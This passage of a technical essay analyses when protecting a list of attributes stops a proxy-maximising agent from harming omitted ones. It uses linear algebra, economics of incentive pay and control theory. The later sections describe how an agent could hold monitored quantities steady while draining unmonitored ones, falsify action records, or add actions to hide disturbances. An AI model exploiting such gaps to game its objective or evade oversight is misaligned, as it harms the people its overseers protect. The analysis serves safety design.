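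Neth also gives a case where Compactness fails and the proxy is harmless. The budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the agent maximises *y*. Each unit it moves from *x* to *y* raises utility by one, so people gain however low *x* goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect trouble where trades become less worthwhile as they continue, because each further unit is worth less to people or takes more resources to produce.

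Theorem 2's Compactness condition still holds when the agent must keep a list of attributes fixed, provided it held in the original problem. Fixing attributes takes a slice through each of the sets in the definition, and a slice through a compact set is compact. A single omitted attribute can still take utility below any given level if it can fall far enough, however many others the designer protects. The last omission from the recommender's list lowered people's utility by only 0.9 units relative to the start because well-being stopped falling at zero.

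Neth doubted that real lower bounds are so low, and also objected that Compactness excludes any limit to how bad things can get. Consider again the agent that maximises *x*, but replace people's utility *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks every pair of states in the same order but never falls below zero. The agent's behaviour and people's ranking of the outcome stay the same. But every state now has a utility of at least zero, so the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget is unbounded, and Compactness fails. A test for harm should not give a different result when people's ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

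### Which omissions leave people worse off

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. When it holds, an agent that settles in the way Theorem 1 describes misses every best feasible state, because it has driven all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds.

The fair comparison is with the best state that the list allows. In the original recommender, with engagement and diversity held at 5, that state has revenue and well-being both at 5. Well-being is above zero there, so Minimal Balance holds and, as expected, the agent ends with 17.1 when it could have had 20. A designer would have to recheck the condition for each list, since freezing one attribute can change which mix of the others is best. The condition is also weak, because an agent that misses the best state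 may still improve greatly on the present one.

*Actual Balance* is Neth's name for the weaker condition described earlier, that losing some omitted attribute entirely would leave people worse off than today, whatever else improved. In the recommender, if well-being is zero, utility is highest when revenue, engagement and diversity are about 5.8 each. That utility is 17.3, below the current 18. By symmetry, the same is true of losing engagement or diversity.

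Protecting more attributes only takes options away from the agent, so it can't create a state in which people are satisfied even though well-being is zero. If Actual Balance holds because of well-being, it still holds under every list that leaves well-being free to fall to zero. A list for rival attributes must therefore at least protect, directly or through the span of other entries, every attribute whose collapse nothing else could make up for. In the recommender, that means all three attributes outside the goal.

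Designers could look for such attributes without putting numbers on anyone's utility. Neth proves that Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, so designers need only ask residents whether any attainable district with no hospital service would be as good as the one they have. But this works only for attributes somebody thinks to ask about, which is a serious limitation because a short list is meant to cover the ones nobody thought of.

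Checking attributes one at a time can also miss a danger. Suppose revenue starts at 6, engagement at 5, and diversity and well-being at 3 each, for a utility of 17, and only engagement is protected. If diversity fell to zero, good management could make up for the loss by raising revenue and well-being to about 6.1 each, which would bring utility to 17.2. It could make up for losing well-being in the same way. But an agent that maximises revenue takes both diversity and well-being to zero, and utility falls to 13.7. A stricter test is whether today's state is better than every state in which the protected attributes keep their values and all the omitted ones are at their bounds at once.

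A partial list can also pass that test when the attribute it omits is already near its minimum. If revenue starts at 3, engagement and diversity at 5 each, and well-being at only 1, utility starts at 14. Protecting engagement and diversity then raises utility to 17.1, even though the agent eliminates all the well-being.

### Why a complete list still needs the right goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Proposition 2 that, with complete protection, each gain in a suitable proxy produces an equal gain in utility. The designers build the proxy from people's utility function by treating the unmentioned attributes as constants, which makes it revenue plus 15 in the recommender. The NeurIPS reviewer who complained about strict increase called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem".

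It is useful because it shows how much complete protection demands. Neth points out that designers use proxies because some attributes are difficult or impossible to measure, and an agent would struggle to hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought that holding things constant might be a bad idea even if it were easy, because the world changes on its own. For example, if a growing tree's height is one of the unmentioned attributes, the agent has to keep cutting the tree.

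Proposition 2 also requires the proxy to value the attributes it mentions as people value them. Suppose the agent holds diversity and well-being at 5 and maximises ten times revenue plus engagement. It ends with revenue at about 7.0 and engagement at about 0.7, for a utility of 17.7, slightly lower than at the start. Since the unmentioned attributes haven't changed, the loss comes from giving engagement too little weight.

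In Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, the agent gives up customer satisfaction to serve more meals. They also prove how low human value can fall when the goal includes every attribute. A state is *optimising* if no attribute can rise unless another falls. Their Theorem 6.1 assumes that the feasible states are bounded. It shows that, for any level of human value η, if some optimising state is worth η or less, then some goal that rises with every attribute is guaranteed to take expected human value to η or lower as the agent's power grows without limit. The converse also holds, so if every optimising state is worth more than η, no such goal has this guarantee.

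The "only if" half is simple. A state that such an agent likes best must be optimising, since otherwise the agent could raise one attribute without lowering any other. To prove the "if" half, Cross and colleagues take any optimising state and construct a surface that touches the feasible region only there. They then build a goal that rises with every attribute and is constant along the surface, so the agent likes the chosen state best.

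In the original recommender, revenue at 10 with everything else at zero is an optimising state. Some goal that rewards all four attributes therefore leads to a utility of 10, the same as caring only about revenue. Simple weights give nearly the same result. An agent that maximises a hundred times revenue plus the other three attributes raises revenue almost to 10, leaves the others at about 0.1 each, and ends with a utility of 10.3.

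A protected list limits the damage from bad weights. If engagement and diversity are held at 5, the worst state an optimising agent could still choose has a utility of 17.1. If well-being is held as well, the agent has nothing left to trade off, and any goal that rises with revenue leads it to the same state. Cross and colleagues show only that harmful goals of this kind exist, and they leave open how often training would produce one.

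## Floors, tolerances and gaps in the list

So far, the agent has had to keep each protected attribute at exactly its present value. No real list would require this, because fish stocks fluctuate and surveys miscount them. A practical list would let fish stocks rise, or vary a little in both directions, and it would probably omit something people care about. Each of these departures weakens the protection of omitted attributes, and a designer can use the resource map to calculate by how much.

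### Attributes that may rise but not fall

A *floor* lets an attribute rise but not fall, which gives the agent more room than an exact value does. In the district's first table, where wards and classrooms share one column of staff hours, hospital service equals lighting plus schooling. An agent trying to improve hospital service cannot do so if lighting and schooling must stay exactly as they are. If they have floors instead, the agent can add staff hours, which improves both schooling and hospital service.

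The extra room that floors give the agent also allows harm. Suppose the list contains hospital service and schooling but omits lighting. Exact protection of the two listed attributes also fixes lighting, because lighting equals hospital service minus schooling. Under floors, the agent can add five staff hours and divert five units of grid capacity to the factories. Schooling rises from 6 to 11, hospital service stays at 14, and lighting falls from 8 to 3. This raises factory output if the factories gain more from the power than they lose from the staff hours.

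Because the lighting row is the hospital row minus the schooling row, when schooling rises, which the list permits, lighting can fall by the same amount without lowering hospital service. With floors, an omitted attribute is safe exactly when its row is a weighted sum of the protected rows *with no negative weights*. Such an attribute cannot fall because none of the protected attributes can fall. The converse, that every safe attribute has such weights, is *Farkas' lemma*, which the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas first proved. *Some Applications of the Hahn-Banach Separation Theorem* (2017) describes it as the key result underlying the duality theory of linear programming, the optimisation of weighted sums under linear limits.

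The lemma can be illustrated on graph paper. Let east mean more grid capacity and north mean more staff hours. The hospital arrow points north-east, the schooling arrow points north, and the lighting arrow points east. The hospital and schooling arrows span the whole sheet, but their non-negative weighted sums fill only the wedge between them, called a *cone*, and the lighting arrow lies outside it. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) states a form of the lemma in which a vector lies outside a cone if and only if some other vector has a negative product with it and no negative product with any of the vectors that generate the cone. In the district, that other vector is a change in resources that lowers the omitted attribute without breaching any floor.

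We can find the harmful change by geometry:

1. Let *c* be the point of the cone nearest to the omitted row *o*, and let *d* = *c* − *o*.
2. Take any protected row *p*. A step from *c* in the direction of *p* stays inside the cone, so it cannot lead closer to *o*. This means that *pd* is zero or positive, and *d* breaks no floor.
3. Stretching or shrinking *c* also stays inside the cone and cannot lead closer to *o*, so *cd* is zero.
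4. Since *o* = *c* − *d*, the omitted attribute changes by *od* = *cd* − *d* · *d*, which is minus the squared length of *d*. The attribute falls.

For lighting, the nearest point of the wedge is half a square east and half a square north, so *d* removes half a unit of grid capacity and adds half a staff hour. Ten such steps add up to the change described above.

An exact value is a floor and a ceiling together, and a ceiling on an attribute is a floor under its negative. A designer can therefore mix floors, ceilings and exact values in one list and still apply a single test. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) uses the same device to derive one version of Farkas' lemma from another. To protect lighting without naming it, the list needs a floor under hospital service and a ceiling on schooling, though residents would have trouble seeing why the district must limit schooling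 to protect its streetlights.

By the same test, floors keep the goal from rising exactly when its row, with every sign reversed, lies in the cone of the protected rows. This happens when the factories need no ore and can grow only by taking hours from the schools.

Floors leave the designer with fewer good lists. Of the eight three-entry lists that work in the district under exact protection, only the list of fish stocks, lighting and schooling still works with floors. None of the valued attributes' rows has a negative entry, so adding rows with non-negative weights never cancels anything. The other rows therefore can't be combined to produce the fish row, which depends on water quality alone, and the same is true of the lighting and schooling rows.

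### A lake where floors need a long list

In the district, where the rank is three, three floors are still enough. With other rows, the shortest list can be much longer than the rank. Suppose a round lake has twelve beaches, spaced like the hours on a clock. Water quality at each beach depends on three resources: the lake's average cleanliness, *z*, and how much cleaner the water is towards the east, *x*, and towards the north, *y*. A beach at angle *θ* from due east has water quality *z* + *x* cos *θ* + *y* sin *θ*, so its row is (cos *θ*, sin *θ*, 1).

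If the agent must hold any three beaches at exact values, the other nine cannot change, because the three rows are independent and there are only three resources. With floors, the list needs all twelve beaches, because the rows lie around a cone, like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, and no row is a non-negative weighted sum of the others. A lake with a hundred beaches would need a hundred floors, even with only three resources.

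The danger to short lists is smaller than the count suggests. Suppose the agent wants to foul one of the twelve beaches and the other eleven have floors. It has to tilt the pollution towards that beach while cleaning the lake as a whole, so that the neighbouring beaches don't get worse. To lower that beach by one unit, it has to raise the beach on the opposite shore by almost 14 units. With a hundred beaches, the opposite shore would have to improve by about 1,000 units. An agent that could improve the lake that much would rarely find this the easiest way to do a little damage. A list can therefore fail the Farkas test and still protect an attribute well, if any change that harms the attribute has to be large.

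### Small movements that add up to a large one

Conversely, a list can pass the span test but protect an unlisted attribute badly once the listed attributes have some slack. Suppose a district has two resources, water quality and staff hours, and protects two species of fish. The first species depends only on water quality, so its row is (1, 0). The second also benefits very slightly from staff who patrol for poachers, so its row is (1, 0.01). Schooling depends only on staff hours, so its row is (0, 1).

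Schooling passes the span test because its row is 100 times the second fish row minus 100 times the first. If both species stay exactly level, so does schooling. But suppose the designers allow each species to change by up to one unit, to cover natural variation and survey errors. The agent raises water quality by 1 and removes 200 staff hours. The first species rises by 1. The second gains 1 from the cleaner water and loses 2 from the missing patrols, so it falls by 1. Both changes are within tolerance, but schooling falls by 200.

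The weights show how this happens. Let *o* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, and let each protected attribute *i* move by at most *t*ᵢ. The omitted attribute then moves by at most

|*w*₁|*t*₁ + … + |*w*ₙ|*t*ₙ.

If the protected rows are independent, the agent can reach this limit by moving each protected attribute as far as its tolerance allows, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Here the limit is 100 + 100 = 200. The next table shows how the limit changes with the angle between the protected rows when every tolerance is 1.

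| Protected rows | Weights that give (0, 1) | Most that schooling can move |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) | −100 and 100 | 200 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | −10 and 10 | 20 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 |

All four lists have rank two, so the rank test cannot distinguish them. They differ in what numerical analysts call *conditioning*. A change in resources of length one moves the protected attributes by some total distance, found by combining their individual movements with Pythagoras' rule. For the two fish species, the largest such distance is about 1.41 and the smallest is about 0.007. Their ratio, about 200, is the list's *condition number*. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a large ratio means that some sizeable change in resources barely changes the protected attributes.

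The two fish species would probably rise and fall together in the district's records, although correlation in observed data can have other causes. If a designer picked both because they are easy to count, protecting the second would add little to protecting the first.

Adding a third entry can help even when it leaves the rank unchanged. If the district also protects an attribute with the row (1, 1), the most that schooling can move drops from 200 to 2. Many sets of weights now produce the schooling row, each giving its own limit, and the lowest limit is exact. This follows from linear-programming duality, a theorem that equates the best values of two paired optimisation problems. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* derives the theorem from Farkas' lemma. For floors with a tolerance, where each protected attribute may fall by at most *t*ᵢ, the same rule holds with non-negative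 weights only. If no such weights exist, only the agent's own reach limits how far the omitted attribute can fall.

The larger district does well by this measure. With a tolerance of 1 on each of fish stocks, lighting and schooling, hospital service can move by at most 2 and child health by at most 3. Shorter lists rely more on each entry, so a designer with noisy surveys has good reason to list more than the minimum, as long as the extra entries don't block the goal.

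### How much a missing entry can cost

When an omitted row fails the span test, splitting it into a spanned part and a remainder *u*, which earlier gave the harmful direction, also gives a limit to the harm. Suppose the agent can change resources by at most a distance *R*, and holds every protected attribute exactly. Along any free direction *d*, the spanned part contributes nothing, so the omitted attribute changes by *ud*. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that size when they point the same way. The largest possible loss is therefore

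length of *u* × *R*.

With only fish stocks and lighting on the list, the remainder for hospital service has length 1, so moving six staff hours into the factories lowers hospital service by six units. If hospital service depended much more on lighting than on staff, the remainder would be a smaller share of its row, but the loss would be the same, because it depends on the remainder's length and not on that share.

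For floors, the distance from the omitted row to the cone takes the place of the remainder's length. In the first example, the lighting row is about 0.71 from the wedge. The change that took away five units of grid capacity and added five staff hours has length 7.1, and it lowered lighting by 5, or about 0.71 per unit of length. Leaving out one floor does so little damage on the lake because each beach's row is close to the cone that the others generate. The distance is only about 0.10 with twelve beaches and about 0.0014 with a hundred.

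The losses from tolerances and gaps add. If each protected attribute can move by *t*ᵢ and the omitted row also has a remainder *u*, the loss is at most the weighted sum of the tolerances plus the length of *u* times *R*. Better surveys shrink the first term, but only a better list or a less capable agent shrinks the second.

The bound covers the worst possible goal, and a particular goal may do less harm. An agent that can travel a distance *R* and wants factory output moves in the direction that raises output fastest without disturbing the list. With fish stocks and lighting protected, it adds ore and removes staff hours in equal amounts, and hospital service falls by about 0.71 per unit of distance instead of the worst-case 1. If the factories needed trained staff, so that output rose with staff hours in public service, hospital service would improve despite the same gap in the list. Designers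 who know the goal well could give this some weight, but the bound is the safer guide if the goal might change.

### What economists learned from paying people

Economists arrived at the same geometry by studying how to pay employees whose work has many parts. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer sees only noisy measures of the result, and these can be far fewer than the tasks. Their examples include teachers' pay and contracts for remodelling a house. Builders often finish late, which is hard on the owners, yet these contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the owner cannot measure other qualities of the work, such as courtesy and attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into these, and that a builder on a flat fee will still do a reasonable amount of work. The best contract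 then has no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk, because any bonus would draw all the effort to the measured task.

Feltham and Xie turned this into a problem about vectors in 1994. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) restates their model, in which the employer's benefit is a weighted sum of the worker's efforts, and so is the performance measure, apart from noise. Each set of weights forms a vector. In a simple case from Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the employer values only the first of two tasks but the measure counts both equally, so the vectors point in different directions. The worker then spends effort on the worthless task, which Holmström calls manipulation.

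His example is Wells Fargo, a bank that paid branch managers for selling more products to each customer. As sales targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, recalls that AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and got programs that were longer than necessary. Thiele uses the angle between the two arrows to measure how far such a scheme distorts a worker's effort.

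An employer with several measures can combine them, so the relevant angle is between the objective and the *span* of the measures. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) calls the squared cosine of this angle the *congruity* of the measures. It equals the squared length of the objective's spanned part divided by the squared length of the whole objective. Congruity is 1 when the objective lies in the span and 0 when it is at right angles to every measure.

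In Budde's model, the worker doesn't mind risk, and the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts. The index is then also the fraction of the best possible surplus that a contract based on those measures can achieve. Budde's example has two tasks of equal value and a measure that counts the first task twice as heavily as the second. Ideally, the worker would put one unit of effort into each. Under the best contract based on that measure, the worker puts 1.2 units into the first task and 0.6 into the second, and the surplus is 0.9 instead of 1, which matches the index of 9/10.

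Budde applied this to the balanced scorecard, a management tool that combines financial measures with others such as customer satisfaction. Kaplan and Norton, who devised the scorecard, worried that paying managers by a formula based on it would have unintended consequences. To examine this worry, Budde gave two definitions:

- A set of measures is *balanced* if no change in the worker's efforts can move one measure while leaving the other measures and the objective where they were.
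- A set is *minimal* if its rows are independent.

Under Proposition 1, a linear pay formula can induce the ideal effort if the measures are balanced, and every measure carries a nonzero weight in that formula if they are also minimal. The proof uses the same fact as the span test. Budde states the first part for all balanced sets, but it also requires the measures to be independent. For example, if the objective is (0, 1), two copies of the measure (1, 0) count as balanced because neither copy can change without the other, but no combination of them reflects the objective at all.

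Under Corollary 1, no explicit contract can induce the ideal effort if the measures are minimal and balanced and include at least one that a court cannot verify, such as some customer surveys. Similarly, if a protected list's rows are independent and an omitted attribute depends on all of them with nonzero weights, removing any entry takes that attribute out of the span. In the district, child health depends in this way on fish stocks and lighting, so it loses its protection if either leaves the list.

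*Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* likewise finds that an employer with enough informative measures can remove the distortion altogether, but that this is worth doing only if the required combination also makes the evaluation as precise as possible. Multiplying the difference between the two fish species by 100 gives a formula that points in exactly the right direction but could be imprecise, because it also multiplies every error in the surveys by 100.

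### Rewarding a measure and holding it fixed

In all these papers, workers are rewarded for raising their measures, whereas a protected list holds the measures fixed. Budde's worker dislikes effort and makes it only where it raises pay, so all the effort lies inside the span of the measures and none goes to the part of the objective outside it. The district's agent can move only at right angles to the span, which is where the unprotected part of an omitted attribute lies. With a poor list, the district therefore risks the agent using up whatever is left exposed, rather than neglecting it as a worker with poor measures might.

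An index that would satisfy an employer may therefore be too low for a protected list. With an index of 0.99, the employer loses 1% of the surplus. But if an omitted row has length one and an index of 0.99 with respect to the protected rows, its remainder has a squared length of 0.01 and so a length of 0.1. An agent that can change resources by 50 units can then lower the attribute by 5. Budde's example, with an index of 0.9, would leave a remainder of about 0.32 for each unit of the objective's length. A remainder of 0.01 would require an index of 0.9999.

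Budde's treatment of unverifiable measures suggests a way to deal with a small remainder. An employer can promise a discretionary bonus for work that no court could check, but may be tempted to break the promise. In the example with two tasks, a bonus for all the effort would have to be 1, and the worker could believe the promise only if the employer discounted the future by at most 10% per period. If a formal contract rewards the verifiable measure and the bonus covers only the difference between the resulting effort and the ideal, a bonus of 1/10 is enough, and the promise is credible at discount rates of up to 100%. The designers of a protected list could similarly leave the spanned part of each omitted attribute to the list and ask people to review only changes with a large component along the remainder. The designers would have to know the resource map well enough to recognise such changes.

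They would also have to know what the agent finds easy to do, because the index depends on it. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) showed this with a case like Holmström's, where only the first of two tasks has value but the measure counts both. If doing one task makes the other neither easier nor harder, the index is 1/2. If doing one makes the other easier, the ideal worker does some of both anyway, and the index rises to 3/4. Schnedler proved that, among equally noisy measures, one aligned with the employer's benefit is reliably the best only when all tasks are equally hard and don't interact. Otherwise, the best measure can be almost at right angles to the benefit.

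The distance *R* has the same hidden dependence, because it is defined as if a unit of ore and a staff hour were equally hard for the agent to change. If the agent could bring in 20 units of ore but move only two hours of nurses' time, hospital service could fall by at most 2, however large *R* was in units of ore.

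## Attributes that depend on resources through curves and over time

Fish suffer when water is too warm and when it is too cold, and a polluted river can take years to spoil a lake. A fixed resource map captures neither effect, because it implies that one more unit of clean water always helps fish immediately and by the same amount. The spanning condition has one version for curved effects and another for delayed ones.

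### Gradients in place of rows

The attributes are given by *s* = *f*(*r*), where *f* may curve. Near any state, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so its slopes there can be used in place of a row. The *gradient* of an attribute is the list of these slopes, one for each resource. If a fishery's catch equals water quality times hours fished, its gradient is (6, 10) when quality is 10 and hours are 6. This gradient changes when quality or hours change.

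An omitted attribute passes the *gradient test* at a state if its gradient there is a weighted sum of the protected attributes' gradients. Suppose the agent moves the resources gradually while holding every protected attribute constant. The omitted attribute then stays constant too, as long as it passes the gradient test at every state along the way, because the reasoning behind the span test applies to the gradients at each moment. The weights can differ from state to state.

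Checking gradients at a single state can give the wrong answer. If the list protects *q* and the omitted attribute is *q* + *h*², the test passes at *h* = 0 because the two gradients are identical there, but raising *h* to 3 while *q* stays fixed adds 9 to the omitted attribute. If the list protects *r*³ and the omitted attribute is *r*, the test fails at *r* = 0 because the gradient of *r*³ is zero there, even though fixing *r*³ fixes *r*. Montanari, Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems*, therefore require a test of this kind to hold throughout a neighbourhood, and prove only that passing it is sufficient. Kravaris (2025), in *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers*, also derives sufficient conditions and applies the method to two chemical reactors.

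Even when an attribute passes the gradient test almost everywhere, it is protected only locally. Let *r* be the number of degrees by which the sea is warmer than the fish's ideal, and let fish stocks be 20 − *r*². Bathers prefer warmer water, so their comfort rises with *r*. At *r* = 2, fish stocks are 16, and bathing passes the gradient test. But fish stocks are also 16 at *r* = −2. Protecting them fixes the size of *r* but not its sign, so bathers could still end up with colder water.

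An agent that must keep stocks at exactly 16 while it slowly cools the water cannot leave *r* = 2. If someone counts the fish only once a year, it can cool the sea by four degrees between counts, to *r* = −2, where stocks are 16 again. It can also do this if stocks only have to stay at or above 16, because they rise to 20 on the way and then fall back to 16. If stocks depended on two such departures from the ideal, say 20 − *r*₁² − *r*₂², the states with stocks of 16 would form a circle, and the agent could move gradually from one side to the other while keeping stocks at exactly 16.

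Protecting fish stocks protects bathers least when the temperature is ideal for fish. At *r* = 0 the slope is zero, and a tolerance of one unit of fish lets the temperature drift by a full degree each way. At *r* = 2 the same tolerance allows a drift of only about a quarter of a degree. An attribute at its best possible level is a weak guide to the resources it depends on, so a designer who picks the healthiest attributes for the list may be picking ones that protect the others poorly.

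### What measurements reveal over time

When resources affect one another over time, a few measurements can reveal more than their own rows suggest. Consider two water tanks. The upper one drains into the lower one, and the lower one drains away. Let *x* be the level of the lower tank and *y* the level of the upper. In suitable units,

*x* changes at the rate *y* − *x* + *v*, and *y* changes at the rate *w* − *y*,

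where *v* and *w* are the amounts of water that taps add to the lower and upper tanks each hour. A gauge on the lower tank gives *x*. It also gives the rate at which *x* changes, and anyone who knows *v* can then work out *y*.

The same method works for any number of resources. Let the vector *r* change at the rate *Mr* + *Bu*. The matrix *M* records how the resources affect one another's rates of change, the vector *u* lists the *inputs*, such as tap settings, and *B* records how each input pushes each resource. As before, *P* contains the rows of the attributes that someone measures. Control theorists build the *observability matrix* as follows:

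1. The measurements themselves give *Pr*, so the first rows are those of *P*.
2. The measurements change at the rate *PMr* + *PBu*. If the inputs are known, subtract *PBu*. What is left is *PMr*, so add the rows of *PM*.
3. The rate at which that rate changes gives *PM*²*r* in the same way. Add the rows of *PM*².
4. Continue up to *PM*ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of resources. Further rows add nothing, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes *M*ⁿ a weighted sum of lower powers of *M*.

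The measurements determine a target attribute with row *o* if and only if adding *o* to this matrix leaves its rank unchanged. This property is called *functional observability*. If the rank rises, some change *d* in the starting state alters the target without ever affecting the measurements. For the tanks, *P* is (1, 0) and *PM* is (−1, 1). These rows have rank two, so they determine *y*.

Montanari and colleagues, whose 2022 paper applied this rank test to large networks, illustrate it with a system of ten variables. Sensors measure the fifth and eighth, and the target is the tenth. The observability matrix has rank nine, so nobody can recover the full state, because the ninth variable never influences a sensor, even indirectly. The tenth variable does influence a sensor, and adding its row to the matrix leaves the rank at nine, which means it can be recovered. An *observer*, a program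 that estimates what the sensors don't measure, needs to track only two quantities to estimate the tenth variable.

They also found a condition that requires only a diagram of which variables influence which:

- A chain of influence leads from every target to some sensor.
- No target belongs to a minimal set of variables that directly influence fewer variables and sensors than the set has members.

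The second part rules out cases such as two variables that affect only the same third variable, which shows only their combined effect. A target whose level affects its own rate of change, as a draining tank's does, always satisfies this part. *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2023) later restated the result with an extra assumption, which such targets also satisfy.

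The condition holds for almost every choice of numbers in the diagram, but not all. If two tanks drain into a third at exactly the same rate, a gauge on the third reveals their total but never their separate levels. Systems built from identical parts could easily have matching rates like these.

In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues examined, recovering the full state requires sensors on 8–16% of the metabolites. If only 1% of metabolites, chosen at random, are targets, sensors on 0.17–0.24% are enough. Adding targets increases the number of sensors needed, though less than proportionally, until it reaches the number needed for the full state. A single well-placed sensor can reveal 78–85% of all metabolites. These figures come from wiring diagrams with simple diffusion added, so they are better evidence of how the networks are connected than of how real cells behave.

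The 2022 paper also simulates an epidemic that spreads between American cities through air travel. A model of travel and infection, combined with data on deaths in four cities, gave much better estimates of when infections would peak in 15 other cities than the model alone did when it started from a wrong guess about where the outbreak began.

Curves and time combine in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. Someone who records only the first variable can always work out the second from the first's rate of change. But the third affects the second's rate of change only through its product with the first, so recovering the third requires dividing by the first, which fails when the first is zero. In simulations with slightly noisy data, Montanari and colleagues found large errors in the reconstructed state when the first variable was near zero, although the second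 remained accurate. The system also has a symmetry like the one in the fish example. Reversing the signs of the first two variables leaves the third unchanged, so someone who records only the third cannot tell a state from its mirror image.

### When the agent chooses the inputs

These results don't imply that holding one attribute constant protects most of a network, even if one sensor can reveal most of it. The observer reading the sensor knows the inputs, but an agent that chooses the inputs can keep the measurements constant while other parts of the network change.

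Suppose first that the agent has one action, a valve that sends equal amounts of water to both tanks, so that *v* = *w*. Each tank receives 5 units an hour, and the levels are steady at *x* = 10 and *y* = 5. The list protects *x*. To keep *x* at 10, the agent must set the valve to 10 − *y*, and the upper tank's level then changes at the rate 10 − 2*y*. That rate is zero at *y* = 5, so keeping the lower tank's level constant also keeps the upper tank's level constant.

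If the agent instead has a separate tap for each tank, it closes the upper tap, because pumping water to the upper tank uses more power and the agent wants that power for the factories. The upper tank drains, and the agent opens the lower tap just enough to replace the water that no longer arrives from above.

| Hours after closing the upper tap | Upper tank, *y* | Lower tap, *v* | Lower tank, *x* |
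|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10 |

The observability matrix is the same in both cases, because it depends on *M* and *P* and not on *B*. Someone who knows the tap settings can still compute *y* exactly at every moment, even though *y* is completely unprotected. It equals *x* plus the rate of change of *x*, minus *v*, which after an hour gives 10 + 0 − 8.2 = 1.8.

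Observability could therefore be useful for monitoring. Designers who keep an accurate record of the agent's actions can calculate omitted attributes from protected ones and intervene when one falls. But they still have to think of each attribute first, which a short list was mainly supposed to make unnecessary. The calculations also depend on the record being accurate. In the epidemic model, an agent that could secretly change how many people travel would make the estimates of infections wrong.

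Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives a stricter rank test for inputs that nobody knows. It adds a column to the observability matrix for each input that could have affected the measurements. With separate taps, the enlarged matrix for the tanks begins like this:

| Row | *x* | *y* | *v* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tank's level | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
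| Its rate of change | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target: upper tank's level | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last two columns, the target row is the sum of the first two rows. With them, it is not a weighted sum of those rows, because any sum that produces the 1 under *y* also puts a 1 under *v*. If the only tap fed the upper tank, the column for *v* would disappear and the target would meet the spanning condition.

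The test is stricter than protection requires. It also fails for the single valve, where the agent could not change the upper tank's level. If the upper tank had started at 7 instead of 5, it would have drifted down to 5 by itself while the lower tank stayed at 10. The test fails because of this drift, even though the agent did not cause it and cannot use it.

### The changes an agent can reach without moving the list

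Control theorists have studied a closely related problem since the late 1960s, under the name of disturbance decoupling. An engineer wants to shield certain variables, such as the voltage in part of a power grid, from disturbances elsewhere. An agent with a protected list has the same task, except that it creates the disturbances itself. The branch of mathematics that grew out of this problem, *geometric control theory*, gives an exact criterion for linear systems that start in a steady state:

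1. Begin with the free directions, the changes in resources that leave every protected attribute where it is.
2. Keep only the changes from which the agent can stop the system drifting out of this set. Repeat with the smaller set until nothing more drops out, which takes at most as many rounds as there are resources. The changes that remain are those the agent could sustain forever without moving a protected attribute.
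3. Among these, find the changes the agent can actually bring about from the steady state while every protected attribute stays constant.

An omitted attribute is safe exactly when no change from step 3 moves it. *On the well-posedness in the solution of the disturbance decoupling* defines the sets in steps 2 and 3. In the example with one valve, the difference between these sets is the drift. *New geometric results in eigenstructure assignment* (2019) links the part of the step 2 set outside the step 3 set to the system's *invariant zeros*, which determine the speed of the drift regardless of what the agent does. With one valve, any gap between *y* and 5 shrinks at an hourly rate of twice its current size.

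Every change found in step 3 is a free direction, so an attribute that passes the original span test is safe however the system evolves. The new criterion can only add to the set of safe attributes. The span test describes the worst case, in which the agent can push every resource independently. No free direction then drops out at any step, so the new criterion adds no safe attributes.

For weaker agents, the number of independent actions matters. Holding one attribute constant generally uses up one action, as the lower tap shows. Trégouët and Kreiss (2023), in *Input Redundancy under Input and State Constraints*, call a system redundant if different inputs can produce the same output from the same starting state. If the protected attributes are the output, an agent with more independent actions than protected attributes always has such redundancy, and can use it to change some resource without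 changing any protected attribute. An agent with as many actions as protected attributes, or fewer, usually has no redundancy, so holding those attributes constant determines everything it does. In principle, protecting three attributes could restrain an agent with three independent actions, even in a district with a thousand resources.

Choosing a list on that basis would be risky, because an agent that begins with one valve can pay a plumber to install a second, and the list may then no longer protect the upper tank. The agent also doesn't need to control the whole district. *Geometric Control Theory Over Networks* (Lebon and Altafini, 2025) shows that shielding chosen nodes of a network amounts to blocking, or exactly cancelling, every path from the disturbance to those nodes. When every node can be measured, the smallest set of control points that does this can be computed with standard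 algorithms for finding a network's narrowest bottleneck. If everything the agent disturbs reaches the protected attributes through a few bottlenecks, the agent needs only a few extra actions to hide the disturbance.

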